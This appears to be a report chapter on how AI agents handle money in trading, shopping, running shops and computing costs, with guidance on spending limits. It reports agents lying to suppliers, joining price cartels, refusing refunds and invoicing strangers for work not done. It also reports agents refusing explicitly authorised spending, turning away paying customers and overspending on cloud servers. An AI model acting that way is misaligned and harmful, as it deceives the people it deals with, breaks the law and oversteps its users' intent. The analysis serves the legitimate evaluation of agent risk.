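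The effect of luck on an agent's measured alpha shrinks slowly as its track record grows. Alpha measured over one year had a typical standard error of 7.2 percentage points, so an agent would need an alpha of about 14% to distinguish its result from chance. With that much noise each year, confirming an alpha of 3% would take more than twenty years.

Wang tested the agents' stock picking by replacing the company in each of their 9,101 purchases and sales with a random one from the same sector on the same day. On average, the agents' runs ranked at the 54th percentile of these random versions, where 50 means no skill.

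Agents can make different choices when they face the same situation. Barton and colleagues showed several models the same market situations three times and required them to open a position each time. Claude Fable 5 changed the asset or the direction of its bet in 35% of situations, and two Qwen models did so in 90% to 95%. The changed choices performed no better or worse than the original ones.

### How much risk the agents took in Wang's test

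The prompt in Wang's main test didn't specify a trading style, so the models had to decide how much to invest. The average share of the account held in stocks ranged from 2% in one run to 98% in another. A user who gives no instructions about risk could end up with almost any share in that range.

The agents also changed their exposure to stocks at bad times. They held 69% of their money in stocks at the market's peak in February 2020, 14% at its low in March, and only 42% at the end of June, after most of the recovery. A saver with thirty years until retirement would have wanted them to keep their stocks throughout.

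Adding a short rule to the prompt, to keep at least 30% in cash in uncertain or declining markets, lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's average share in stocks by 30.3 percentage points. The share was lower with the rule than without it in all six pairs of runs, and the largest fall from a peak shrank by 9.4 points. The effect on returns was too uncertain to measure.

The agent may have cut more than the rule required. Keeping 30% in cash never requires a cut of more than 30 points, and the rule did not apply in good markets, so the average cut should have been smaller. The estimate is rough because it comes from only six pairs, but a user who sets such a rule should check how much cash the agent actually holds.

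In another of Wang's experiments, models could borrow to hold positions worth up to twice their account, but none borrowed. This supports the view that the DX agents' leverage of 5 came from their settings rather than from a general tendency to borrow, although the models and markets also differed.

### What to ask for in a performance report

A user should first ask whether an agent's returns came from real money, simulated trades at live prices, or a replay of past markets. Simulations can leave out costs, and in a replay the model may already know what happened. Given no data, GPT-5.6 Luna recalled how individual shares had moved in 2022, and its answers had a correlation of 0.69 with the actual movements. A replay can also show an agent news before it was published. In Wang's test, a simple rule for trading on company news earned 0.32% per trade when the replay matched headlines to prices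 by date, but lost 0.07% when the agent saw each headline only after publication.

The report should then show how much risk the agent took: the average and highest share of the money in risky assets, the leverage, the largest fall from a peak, and any liquidations. The user needs these figures separately for calm and volatile periods, since the DX agents' leverage stayed constant even though their risk differed nearly sixfold. A fair benchmark for the agent's return is a mix of an index fund and cash with the same average exposure. In Wang's 2026 period, the market rose 12.1% and the agents held 57% in stocks on average. A mix with that share in stocks would have earned about 7% plus interest on the cash, while the best model averaged 8.1%.

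To judge how much of a result was due to luck, the user should ask for the results of every account that used the same agent and settings, including closed ones. The median and the share of accounts that made a profit are more useful than the total. In the first DX system, users withdrew 92% of their ether overall, but the median vault lost half its value. If only one account exists, the provider can run the agent several times and report the spread of results. Barton and colleagues found that a 15-minute change in an agent's schedule could turn a gain of $21 into a loss of $88. Any claim of skill should come with an alpha and its margin of error.

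Finally, the report should list the settings and written instructions in force at each trade, so that a user can see whether the agent ignored a slider, followed a deleted strategy, or took more or less exposure than they had asked for. The user can check this within weeks, long before anyone could tell whether the agent has skill.

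## Delegating purchases and running a shop

A trading agent's risks come mostly from prices that anyone can look up, while much of a shopping agent's risk comes from the seller and the terms of the purchase. The goods may be faulty or never arrive, the seller may not give refunds, and a small first payment may commit the user to many more.

Suppose a user wants headphones that cost $100 from a familiar shop. An unknown seller offers them for $85, but there is a 10% chance that nothing arrives and the money is lost. The user would then have to buy from the familiar shop, so the expected cost of trying the unknown seller is $85 + 0.1 × $100 = $95. A risk-neutral user should try the unknown seller, but a user who would pay more than $5 to avoid a possible bill of $185 should buy from the familiar shop.

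A subscription puts more money at risk than its first payment. A service priced at $5 for the first month and $20 a month afterwards costs $225 over the first year if nobody cancels it, but an agent that looks only at the checkout price would treat it as a $5 purchase.

A shop can also buy stock that it fails to sell. If an item costs $2, sells for $3 and is worthless if unsold, a risk-neutral owner should buy one more only if the chance of selling it is above 2/3. A cautious owner would want a higher chance.

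An agent takes a risk when it buys without asking, and also when it waits for an answer. Suppose it finds a non-refundable ticket for $400 and estimates a 5% chance that it has misunderstood the dates. Buying at once has an expected loss of $20. If the fare has a 10% chance of rising by $50 before the user replies, asking adds $5 to the fare on average and also interrupts the user. The agent should probably ask. For a $10 purchase with the same chance of error, the expected loss is 50 cents, and most users would rather not be asked.

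### Choosing a seller and closing a deal

A tester can study these choices in a mock shop. *AI Agents Decline Free Beer but Have a Big Heart*, by Cesarano, Andersson and colleagues, describes one called ACES, which Allouah and co-authors built in 2025. Agents look at product listings and name the product they would buy, without spending any money.

Researchers could also use such a shop to measure how much risk an agent takes, as in the flight test described earlier. If the headphone listing stated the unknown seller's 10% failure rate, a risk-neutral agent would switch to the familiar seller once the unknown seller's price rose above $90.

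In Project Deal, a marketplace where Claude agents traded Anthropic employees' belongings, the agents never went back to their users for approval once trading began. Anthropic ran four versions of the marketplace at the same time, and people exchanged goods in only one of them. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ran a Marketplace and Bots Closed Every Deal* reports that participants were broadly satisfied and that 46% would pay for a similar service. But one agent bought an employee a snowboard he already owned, which he could have prevented if the agent had asked him first.

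### A shop that lost money

For a longer test with real money, Anthropic worked with Andon Labs, a company that has AI agents run businesses to see how they behave. Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published in June 2025, describes the first phase. For about a month, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers. It was told to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Andon Labs staff restocked the shop and, without the agent knowing, acted as its wholesaler.

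The shop lost money. Its steepest loss came when Claudius bought a lot of metal cubes, which had become a craze among employees, and sold them for less than it had paid.

That loss came mainly from a poor estimate, not an appetite for risk. Claudius had quoted prices without looking up what the cubes cost, and eagerness to satisfy customers probably made the problem worse. Selling below cost isn't really a gamble, because it loses money even if the item sells. By the rule for stock, an item that costs $50 and sells for $40 would need a 125% chance of selling to be worth buying.

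Claudius gave discounts because it was too ready to please customers. Employees talked it into issuing discount codes and lowering prices it had already quoted. It also gave away items, from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. When an employee questioned the 25% staff discount, given that 99% of customers were staff, Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Ignorance can't explain why it resumed them, because it had just acknowledged the problem.

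Giving discounts also makes stock riskier. With a 25% discount, the $3 item sells for $2.25, and the shop needs an 89% chance of selling it to break even, instead of 67%. An agent that readily agrees to discounts therefore takes more risk with everything it stocks, even if its attitude to risk stays the same.

Claudius also missed a chance to profit when a customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online. It replied only that it would keep the request in mind. Even a very cautious shopkeeper would have taken the $100 first and then ordered the drinks, so this looks like a failure to notice a profit rather than caution. Claudius also overestimated demand for Coke Zero, which it kept selling for $3 next to a fridge where staff could get it free, even after a customer pointed this out.

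### What made the shop profitable

In its second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the shop used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and expanded to New York and London. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports, based on Anthropic's chart, that the shop lost heavily in April and May 2025 but made a profit every week from October.

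Anthropic says that making Claudius follow procedures was among the most effective changes. Claudius had to check prices and delivery dates with its research tools before quoting them. Prices went up and waits got longer, but both became more realistic. Claudius could now also see what the shop had paid for each item. These changes addressed poor estimates, which had caused some of the worst losses.

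Another new tool let it collect payment from customers before ordering an item, which removes most of the risk of unsold stock.

Adding a supervising agent helped less. Anthropic introduced an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, which set targets for Claudius and had to approve its financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both lost the shop the full price of a sale, while a discount lost only part of it. Seymour denied more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic suspects that the shop made money in spite of Seymour. Seymour ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses. A user who adds a second agent to approve purchases could run into the same problem.

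Anthropic also had a separate agent handle custom merchandise. According to The Decoder, the agent's stress balls had a profit margin of more than 40%, while its branded hats sold at a 50% loss.

The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because Anthropic changed the models, tools and prompts over the same months, and employees also grew tired of pressing for discounts. Claudius couldn't pay for anything itself, so it made its profits with a human checking every purchase.

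### A contract for onions

The shop came closer to a real gamble in the second phase, when an employee asked for a fixed price on onions to be bought in January. Seymour proposed a contract for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. If the market price was higher, the shop would pay the employee the difference, and if it was lower, the employee would pay the shop.

Seymour had found supplier prices from $0.50 to $0.80 a pound. At either end of that range, one side would owe the other $60. If the two ends were equally likely, the contract had an expected value of zero, so a risk-averse shop would have wanted a fee for signing it. Seymour asked for none and called the idea "brilliant".

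This may show some appetite for risk, but Seymour gave no sign of noticing that the shop could lose money. Enthusiasm for a customer's idea explains the offer at least as well. The contract was also illegal, because a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures. Seymour cancelled the plan when another employee pointed this out.

Customers who try to exploit an agent can bankrupt it. Anthropic let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* test both versions of the shop in their newsroom. Futurism reports that an agent there started with $1,000 and went broke after ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) attributes the bankruptcy to reporters manipulating the agent into giving away all its stock. In both accounts, the agent seems to have lost the money by doing what people asked.

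### What a bank balance leaves out

Andon Labs also runs a simulated version of the business, which allows repeated trials. In the original version, *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025), every model had some runs that went badly wrong, for example because it misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order.

In the current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and pays a fee of $2 a day. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late, and customers demand refunds. The run ends early if the agent fails to pay the fee for more than ten days in a row. An agent that does nothing still loses money, because the fees alone would use up the $500 in 250 days.

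Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports results from late September and describes how the models behaved. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five or six runs. Some of the behaviour described comes from a second version of the test, in which agents compete at the same location.

| Model | Average final balance | Conduct |
| --- | --- | --- |
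| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels when competing |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds |

Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, according to Epoch AI. The best model earned about a quarter of that.

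A high balance shows that an agent kept the business going and bought and sold at good prices. Andon Labs finds that the top models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year and are good at finding cheap supplies. None of this measures how much risk the models took. An agent could reach $10,000 by placing small, frequent orders or by repeatedly spending nearly all its cash on stock that happened to sell.

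The average can also hide failures. Suppose one agent ends all five runs with $10,000, while another ends four with $12,375 and one with $500. Both average $10,000, but a cautious user would much prefer the first. The leaderboard can also show a geometric mean, which gives more weight to bad runs and would score the first agent at $10,000 and the second at about $6,500.

Some risks don't show up in the agent's balance. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for each soda but told a new supplier that it paid $1.00. The supplier matched the invented price. A real firm whose agent did this could lose suppliers or end up in court, but the simulation mostly rewards it. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* reports a related criticism from other researchers, who say the AI-simulated suppliers can reward an agent for unrealistic promises.

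Those researchers instead built a 500-day simulation of a startup with fixed rules. Only three of fourteen models finished their best run with more than the $1 million they started with, and Claude Fable 5 finished with the most, $47.15 million. However, ranking models by their best run favours those that take big risks, because it ignores their worse runs.

To measure risk in the vending business, a tester would need the lowest balance in each run, the largest order as a share of the agent's cash, the amount of unsold stock, and how much the agent paid in advance to suppliers it had never used. The tester would also need to analyze the last few weeks separately. Stock left over at the end of the year counts for nothing, so a sensible agent will order less in those weeks, whatever its attitude to risk.

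### Fifteen businesses and twelve sales

Andon Labs has also opened real shops. By August 2025 it had seven vending machines in company offices, with more than $14,000 in sales (Andon Labs, *Safety Report August 2025*, 2025). It later gave an agent a whole shop in San Francisco, which was losing money in September 2026 (Schäfer, *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*). An AI-run café in Stockholm makes fewer than ten sales on most days, and on many days running the model costs at least as much as the café takes in (Tuutti, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*, 2026). These losses are weak evidence of how much risk the agents take, because a shop with hardly any customers will lose money however carefully its agent spends.

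Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* is a more useful comparison. Three models each started five online businesses. Each business had $1,000, a bank account and a debit card, and the goal was to make as much profit as possible in 77 hours, starting on November 30, 2026 (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). All fifteen businesses lost money.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business | Largest loss |
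| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 | $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 | $311 |

Astra ranked first even though it sold nothing. It spent only $65 per business on advertising, refused to accept websites' terms of service, and interpreted a 24-hour delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers.

Whether Astra was too cautious depends on what the owner wanted. For an owner who cared only about the balance after 77 hours, Astra took roughly the right amount of risk, and spending even less would have been better. An owner who put up $1,000 to find out whether a business could work would probably have preferred Fable, whose run at least showed that builders would pay for energy-code reports.

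Fable's losses seem to come more from optimism than from a taste for gambling. Its eleven sales all came through Google adverts, and 1.7% of clicks led to a purchase, so it got about 650 clicks. It spent about $1,710 in total, or at most $2.64 per click. The average sale brought in $63, or about $1.08 per click. Businesses run by people typically make a sale from about 4% of clicks. At that rate, Fable would have taken in $2.54 per click and nearly broken even. This estimate is rough because it rests on so few sales and some of the money went on things other than adverts.

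### Careful with cash, careless with the user's name

Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a similar experiment in which the agents spent little but did a lot of damage. The company gave each of seven agents $300 and a computer, and told them to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. They made no money, and together spent about $360 of their $2,100 on real transactions. Almost all chose to sit idle most of the time. One, based on the model Muse, paused itself for more than 40 hours.

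Yet the agent running on Qwen 3.8 invoiced strangers $12,431 for work it had not done. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices at once. If it hadn't, the business's owner could have faced fraud complaints far more costly than the $300 at stake. Another agent, running on Grok 4.5, collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses from a web forum and sent them spam.

These agents were cautious in how much they spent, but the most serious risks they took would not have shown up in the user's bank account, and a spending limit would not have stopped an agent from sending an invoice.

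### Refusing to spend $5

An agent can fail to spend even when its instructions clearly tell it to. Cesarano and colleagues offered eleven agents a $5 prepaid card as a thank-you gift. The prompt contained the card details, permission to buy anything on the internet, and the line "But please spend it." The card and the money were real, although the paper is partly a joke, written for a humorous computer science conference.

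Seven agents refused and one stalled. The other three chose to donate the money to the Wikimedia Foundation, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Doctors Without Borders. Even these agents were hesitant. One had the researchers make the payment, and another filled in the donation form and then asked whether to submit it.

Cesarano and colleagues attribute the refusals to risk aversion, which they say the models learned from training that treats handling money as dangerous. That explanation seems too simple for some of the agents. MiniMax 2.5 misjudged the odds when it concluded that the card was stolen, an understandable error when a stranger pastes a card number into a chat. Claude's browser extension cited a rule against entering card numbers on websites, so its refusal reflects its developer's policy. Claude Opus 4.6 replied that it had no use for purchases. It had also found a draft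 of the paper in its working folder and guessed that the offer was a test.

The experiment is small, with one trial per agent, and three of the seven refusals came from versions of Claude. A gift to an agent is also an odd purchase because no user wants anything in particular, whereas on an ordinary errand the agent would at least know what to buy.

One of the ChatGPT agents seems to have tried to work out what its user would want anyway. It had access to a security researcher's stored profile, and said it chose the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for digital privacy, because the charity suited the researcher's field. With the profile switched off, the same kind of agent gave the money to Doctors Without Borders.

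How an agent gets access to money may matter more than which model it runs on. Claude models helped run Anthropic's shop for months, using tools built for the job and with people making the payments, but every version of Claude in this experiment turned down $5. A user can find out how an agent will behave by having it make a small purchase through the payment method it will use later.

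## Delegating computing costs

An agent spends money even when it buys nothing, because its user pays for the computing it uses. For an agent that writes software or does research, computing may be the only expense.

### How working costs money

Companies that sell access to models charge by the token, a short piece of text that is often part of a word. *The GPT-5.6 Serialisation Tax* (Vaughan, 2026) lists the prices of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as $5 per million tokens of new input, $0.50 per million tokens of input stored from an earlier step, and $30 per million tokens of output.

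An agent works in steps, and at each step the model rereads the whole conversation so far, including the results of earlier tool calls. Later steps therefore cost more. Suppose each step adds 4,000 tokens for the model to read, and the model writes 500.

| | 50 steps | 100 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New input | $1.00 | $2.00 |
| Rereading | $2.45 | $9.90 |
| Output | $0.75 | $1.50 |
| Total | $4.20 | $13.40 |

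The second fifty steps cost $9.20, more than twice as much as the first fifty. An agent can save money by doing several things in one step. Vaughan cites a developer who grouped tool calls this way and cut usage by 45% on one codebase and 27% on another.

Agents can also run up fees for paid tools, such as a search service that charges per query, and for machines they rent from cloud companies. Retries repeat these costs, and helper agents multiply them because each helper rereads its own conversation. The software developer Simon Willison says GPT-5.6 Sol's Ultra setting makes aggressive use of helper agents.

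The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* describes an extreme case. Peter Steinberger, an engineer at OpenAI, ran about 100 copies of the coding agent Codex at once. In 30 days they made 7.6 million requests, at an average of about 17 cents each.

OpenAI pays Steinberger's bill and treats it as an investment in research. Its heaviest users of agents use more than $7,000 worth of tokens a day, according to The News International's *OpenAI reveals how much researchers spend on AI coding* (2026). Amazon, by contrast, spent $1.8 million on a failed coding project that used Claude, and nobody noticed for nearly five months, as Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Amazon's AI agents racked up huge bills while executives try to explain*.

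### When to stop

An agent that has failed at a task has to decide whether to try again, which is a gamble with the user's money. Suppose another attempt costs $3 and has a 10% chance of producing a result worth $20. The attempt is worth 0.1 × $20 = $2 on average, so the agent should stop or ask. A risk-neutral user wants another attempt only if

chance of success × value of the result > cost of the attempt

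With a $3 attempt and a $20 result, the chance has to be above 15%. A risk-averse user would want a somewhat higher chance.

Money already spent should not affect whether an agent continues. Carrying on just to recover it is the same mistake as chasing losses at a slot machine. An agent that has spent $30 on the $20 result should still continue if another $5 would give it an 80% chance of success, because that chance is worth $16. An agent that has spent only $1 should stop if finishing will cost another $25.

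Earlier failures are evidence about whether the next attempt will work. Suppose an agent can fix half of all bugs of a certain kind, and each attempt at one of those works 40% of the time. It can never fix the other half, and it can't tell in advance which half a bug belongs to.

| Attempt | Chance that the agent can fix this bug at all | Chance that this attempt works | Value of the attempt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
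| First | 50% | 20% | $4.00 |
| Second, after one failure | 37.5% | 15% | $3.00 |
| Third, after two failures | 26.5% | 10.6% | $2.12 |

If each attempt costs $3, a risk-neutral user would pay for the first, be indifferent about the second and refuse the third. An agent that kept assuming a 20% chance of success would keep paying for more attempts, however many had failed.

Asking the user is often sensible here because the agent knows how the work is going, while the user knows what the result is worth. A useful question would include how much the agent has spent, how much more it expects to need and how likely it thinks it is to succeed.

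### Agents expect to finish sooner than they do

The stopping rule works only if the agent can estimate those figures. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability in GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B. The models worked in four environments: box-pushing puzzles, questions that take several searches to answer, real software bugs, and a simulated warehouse business. The budget was in tokens for the first three, while for the warehouse it covered money, time and storage space.

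The researchers first let each agent work to the end and recorded its work and spending. They then replayed the recording to the same model, one turn at a time. At each turn, the model saw only the work and spending so far, and had to give a range for the remaining cost or say that the task was impossible within the budget. The researchers compared its answers with the rest of the recording. Because the model made these estimates after the original run, their cost was not included in the cost of the task.

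In all twenty combinations of model and environment, the models underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it. On runs that eventually failed, they still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Their predictions of success dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

Models that were better at the tasks were only slightly better at estimating the remaining cost. Opus 4.7 fixed the most software bugs (72%), but its estimated ranges contained the true remaining cost only 30% of the time. GPT-5.2 fixed 58%, and its ranges contained the true remaining cost 44% of the time, partly because they were wider.

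Stopping a run as soon as the model declares the task impossible can save money, even if the declaration comes late. Doing so would have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens used in failed runs, depending on the model, but it would have lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points because some of the stopped runs would have succeeded.

Whether early stopping is worthwhile depends on the value of the results it loses. Suppose a firm runs 100 tasks at $4 each, and 40 of them fail. If early stopping halves the tokens used on the failed tasks, it saves $80. If it also loses three results worth $20 each, the firm comes out $20 ahead. If those results are worth $200 each, the firm loses $520.

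The savings also depended heavily on the environment. The warehouse produced the largest savings and 545 of the 562 false alarms. The researchers created its failures by setting targets and budgets after the runs had finished, so that half were out of reach, and those figures are therefore a weak guide to what a real business would save. On the software bugs, the models raised no false alarms, but they caught only 44 of 125 failed runs and saved 7% to 51% of the tokens. On the search questions, most models saved almost nothing because the runs were short.

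All five models have successors, and the researchers allowed them little or no extended reasoning, so current agents may estimate better. But *Where Do Your Tokens Go* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a study by Bai and co-authors that also found poor estimates. Models' forecasts of their own token use were systematically too low and had a correlation of at most 0.39 with actual use. Human experts' ratings of a task's difficulty also predicted its cost poorly.

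### Optimism can look like a taste for risk

An agent that pays $3 for a 10% chance of a $20 result may be risk-seeking, or it may have wrongly estimated the chance at 25%. At 25%, the attempt would be worth $5 on average, so even a slightly cautious agent would pay $3 for it.

An agent that underestimates costs can overspend through a series of decisions that each look sensible. Suppose a task is worth $20 and the agent always expects to finish it for another $3. Each time it spends $3 and finds the task unfinished, spending another $3 still looks worthwhile. After ten rounds, it has spent $30.

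As with the flight booking, extra caution is a poor way to correct for a bad estimate. If the agent requires every attempt to be worth at least twice its cost, it will refuse the bad attempt that it values at $5. But it will also refuse another $3 attempt that it correctly gives a 25% chance of success, and that refusal costs the user $2 on average.

It is better to correct the agent's cost forecasts. If its past tasks cost twice what it predicted, the software around it can double its predictions. The user can also have the agent ask for permission once it has spent more than its first forecast. Better forecasts won't restrain a risk-seeking agent, which needs different instructions or a different model. To tell a risk-seeking agent from one that forecasts badly, a tester can state the true chance of success, as in the lottery tests. If that chance is 10%, only the risk-seeking agent will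 carry on.

Developers can also reduce the optimism through training. When Lin and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on examples from the box-pushing puzzles, the share of cases in which it correctly judged whether it could still finish within the budget rose from 25.5% to about 90%. Part of the gain probably came from learning how to answer, since the untrained model did worse than chance. Estimating the remaining cost was harder, and even after further training, the model's ranges contained the true figure only 47% of the time. Training on one kind of task also carried over poorly to another, so a developer would need examples of the work the agent will do.

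### A catalogue of overruns

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) documents 63 confirmed incidents from 2023 to 2026 in which agents overran their budgets. Khan searched popular open-source agent projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that had either a budget setting or a report about runaway costs. He searched their fault reports for terms such as "infinite loop" and "runaway", and kept 110 of 167 candidates. Besides the 63 incidents, these were mostly design gaps that the developers acknowledged and requests for budget features.

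The catalogue can't be used to estimate how often agents overspend. Khan chose the projects and reports because they showed this kind of failure, and the catalogue does not cover closed products such as the coding tool Cursor. The number of tasks that ran without trouble is also unknown.

| Main mechanism | Reports (of 110) |
| --- | --- |
| A failing step repeats | 27 |
| Users can't see the true cost | 22 |
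| The conversation keeps growing | 13 |
| Stored data multiplies the cost | 13 |
| The software has no overall spending limit | 12 |
| Work spreads to helper agents | 11 |
| The software silently drops a setting | 6 |
| Images or other media inflate the input | 6 |

Many overruns have more than one cause, so a second person who sorted the reports agreed only moderately with these categories, and the exact counts therefore matter little.

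One user lost about $2,150, the largest documented loss. Another spent $235 in four days when Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, got stuck in a loop while compacting its conversation. In a third case, a component that monitored an agent sent up to 2 million tokens to a model in one call, which would cost $10 at GPT-5.6 Sol's price for new input. These sums are far smaller than Amazon's $1.8 million, probably because large companies seldom describe their losses in public fault reports.

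Khan found no case in which anyone prevented an overrun before a user had paid for it, which is unsurprising because prevented overruns don't get reported.

Most of these failures have little to do with an agent's attitude to risk. For example, a program may retry a failing step because nothing counts the attempts, or the software may drop a setting that a more cautious model wouldn't restore. The stopping rule would end many of the retry loops, but only if something applies it after each failure.

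### Five calls that see the same balance

An agent can exceed its budget even when the software checks the balance before every call. Suppose the user allows $20 and the agent has spent $14. It then starts five calls at once, each costing up to $2. The software checks the balance for each call before any of them has finished, so it finds $6 left every time and lets all five proceed. Together they could cost $10, bringing total spending to $24.

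The software can prevent this by reserving the money before each call. It reserves $2 for the first call, which leaves $4, and then $2 each for the second and third, which leaves nothing. It refuses the other two calls, so spending can't exceed $20. If the three calls cost only $1.20 each, the software releases the unused $2.40 and a fourth call can start. It has to check the balance and reserve the money in a single operation, because otherwise it could reserve the same $2 for two calls.

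Khan tested this with three simultaneous calls to Claude Haiku 4.5, using a budget of $0.0006. Each call cost $0.00023, or $0.00069 for all three. Spending exceeded the budget in all 30 trials without reservations, but never with them. The trials were nearly identical, so they show that the remedy works but not how often the problem occurs in practice.

Reservations can also make an agent spend too little. In Khan's test, the software set aside $0.00031 per call, so it allowed only one call, although the budget would have covered two. Khan's default method typically reserves four to six times the actual cost, so an agent that uses it may turn down work its user could afford. Reservations can also be too small for models that reason at length, because providers may charge for hidden reasoning that the ordinary limit on output doesn't cover.

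Helper agents create the same problem when they share a budget. Vaughan describes a Codex setting that applies a single token limit across all of an agent's threads.

The balance for rented machines can be out of date because the bill arrives late. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) describes an agent that had full access to an Amazon cloud account and a deadline to scan DN42, a network run by hobbyists. The agent rented five servers with 48 virtual processors each, then duplicated the equipment by running its set-up script repeatedly. The operator noticed a day later, when Amazon charged $6,531.30 to their card. Amazon later reduced the bill to $1,894. Other DN42 users estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the job.

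Amazon's billing data can lag by up to 24 hours, so checking it would have shown plenty of money left, as the five calls did. Software that reserved each server's expected cost before renting it would not have needed to wait for that data.

The agent had wanted spare capacity in case a machine failed. It was cautious about the scan but reckless with the operator's money, so telling it to "be careful" could have made it rent even more servers. The operator concluded that "next time a better agent is needed". A better agent might not have duplicated the equipment, but Lin and colleagues' results suggest that it could still have misjudged the cost.

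## Setting limits the agent cannot exceed

A user whose agent makes poor forecasts can still limit what its mistakes cost. A spending control is a rule enforced outside the model that blocks, caps or delays a payment, or refers it for approval. It works the same way whether the agent tends to choose risky options, has misjudged the odds or is stuck in a loop.

### Turning a tolerance into rules

Suppose a freelance designer wants an agent to buy her supplies and software. She could lose $600 without changing her plans, and she checks her accounts every Friday. She might set these limits, starting with the total she can lose.

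| Limit | The designer's setting |
| --- | --- |
| Total | $600 in a separate account |
| Per period | $300 in any seven days |
| Per payment | $100 |
| Sellers | Ten shops she already uses, and the agent asks before trying another |
| Leverage | No borrowing |
| Irreversible commitments | The agent asks before any subscription or contract |
| Stop after losses | All buying halts after $150 of losses until she restarts it |

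The $600 caps her loss only if the agent can't reach any other money. Robinhood (2026) limits trading agents to the funds that a customer deposits in a dedicated account. Its credit card for agents has a separate number and a spending limit that only the customer controls. If her account refilled automatically every month, she could lose $7,200 in a year.

The limit per period should depend on how often the user checks. The designer checks every Friday, so she can lose about $300 before she notices, but with the same limit and monthly checks, the agent could lose the full $600 before she noticed.

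The limit per payment caps the cost of a single mistake, which the account balance alone doesn't do. Fireblocks' *x402 agent spending controls*, a guide to small automatic payments, warns that a funded account pays whatever the merchant quotes unless a rule prevents it.

A list of allowed sellers protects against fraud but can make purchases more expensive. The unknown headphone seller described earlier had an expected cost of $95, compared with $100 at the familiar shop, so a strict list would cost a risk-neutral user $5. If the agent instead asks before its first purchase from a new seller, the user can still approve it. *Issuing for agents*, a guide from the payments company Stripe, gives the example of a travel agent's card that works only with airlines and hotels. Users could similarly limit a trading agent to a list of assets that excludes memecoins.

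Subscriptions need a separate rule because a card limit applies to each payment, not to the total. The service that costs $5 for the first month would stay under the designer's $100 limit every month, even though it costs $225 over the year. A single-use card, which stops working after one purchase, would block the later charges, though she might still owe the money.

The stop after losses protects her from a run of mistakes that are each too small to break another limit. It has to count only losses, such as goods that never arrive or, for a trading agent, a fall in the account's value, rather than all spending. But the stop may come too late. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* warns that trading may be difficult to stop in real time and that customers could lose their entire investment.

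An agent may even take more risk as it nears the stop because, like the agent with the gold coin, it may ignore any loss beyond the point where its work ends. The limit on each trade should therefore shrink as the balance falls. If the account is $30 above the stop, the agent should not be able to open a trade that could lose more than $30.

### How limits interact

A limit on each payment does little by itself to control total spending. If that limit is $50 and there is no daily limit, an agent can spend $2,000 across 40 purchases. A daily limit of $150 would stop it after three $50 purchases.

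An agent can also spend more than its limit because of how the provider counts the total. According to Stripe's *Issuing spending controls*, daily limits on its cards reset at midnight UTC, so an agent with a limit of $150 could spend $300 in the few minutes around midnight. A rolling total, which covers the previous 24 hours, avoids this. Stripe's totals can also lag by up to 30 seconds, so an agent stuck in a loop that pays $100 every five seconds could spend about $600 before the total catches up. Tips and fees can arrive later and push spending over a limit. A user who can't afford to lose more than $300 should therefore set the limit somewhat lower.

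Stripe's default limit is $500 a day, which still allows $15,000 of spending in a 30-day month. A limit on one category doesn't restrict the others, so a card with a $40 weekly limit on fast food can still be used to buy anything else.

Payment systems differ in how they combine overlapping limits. Suppose a user allows payments of up to $500 to a print shop, then adds a rule allowing up to $100 to any seller. Stripe applies the strictest limit, so it would decline a $300 payment to the print shop from a card with both limits. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment system for agents, approves a payment if any one rule permits it, so the $300 would go through. Under AESP, adding a stricter rule doesn't lower an existing limit unless the user also deletes the old rule. AESP does require a person to authorise any change that gives an agent more freedom.

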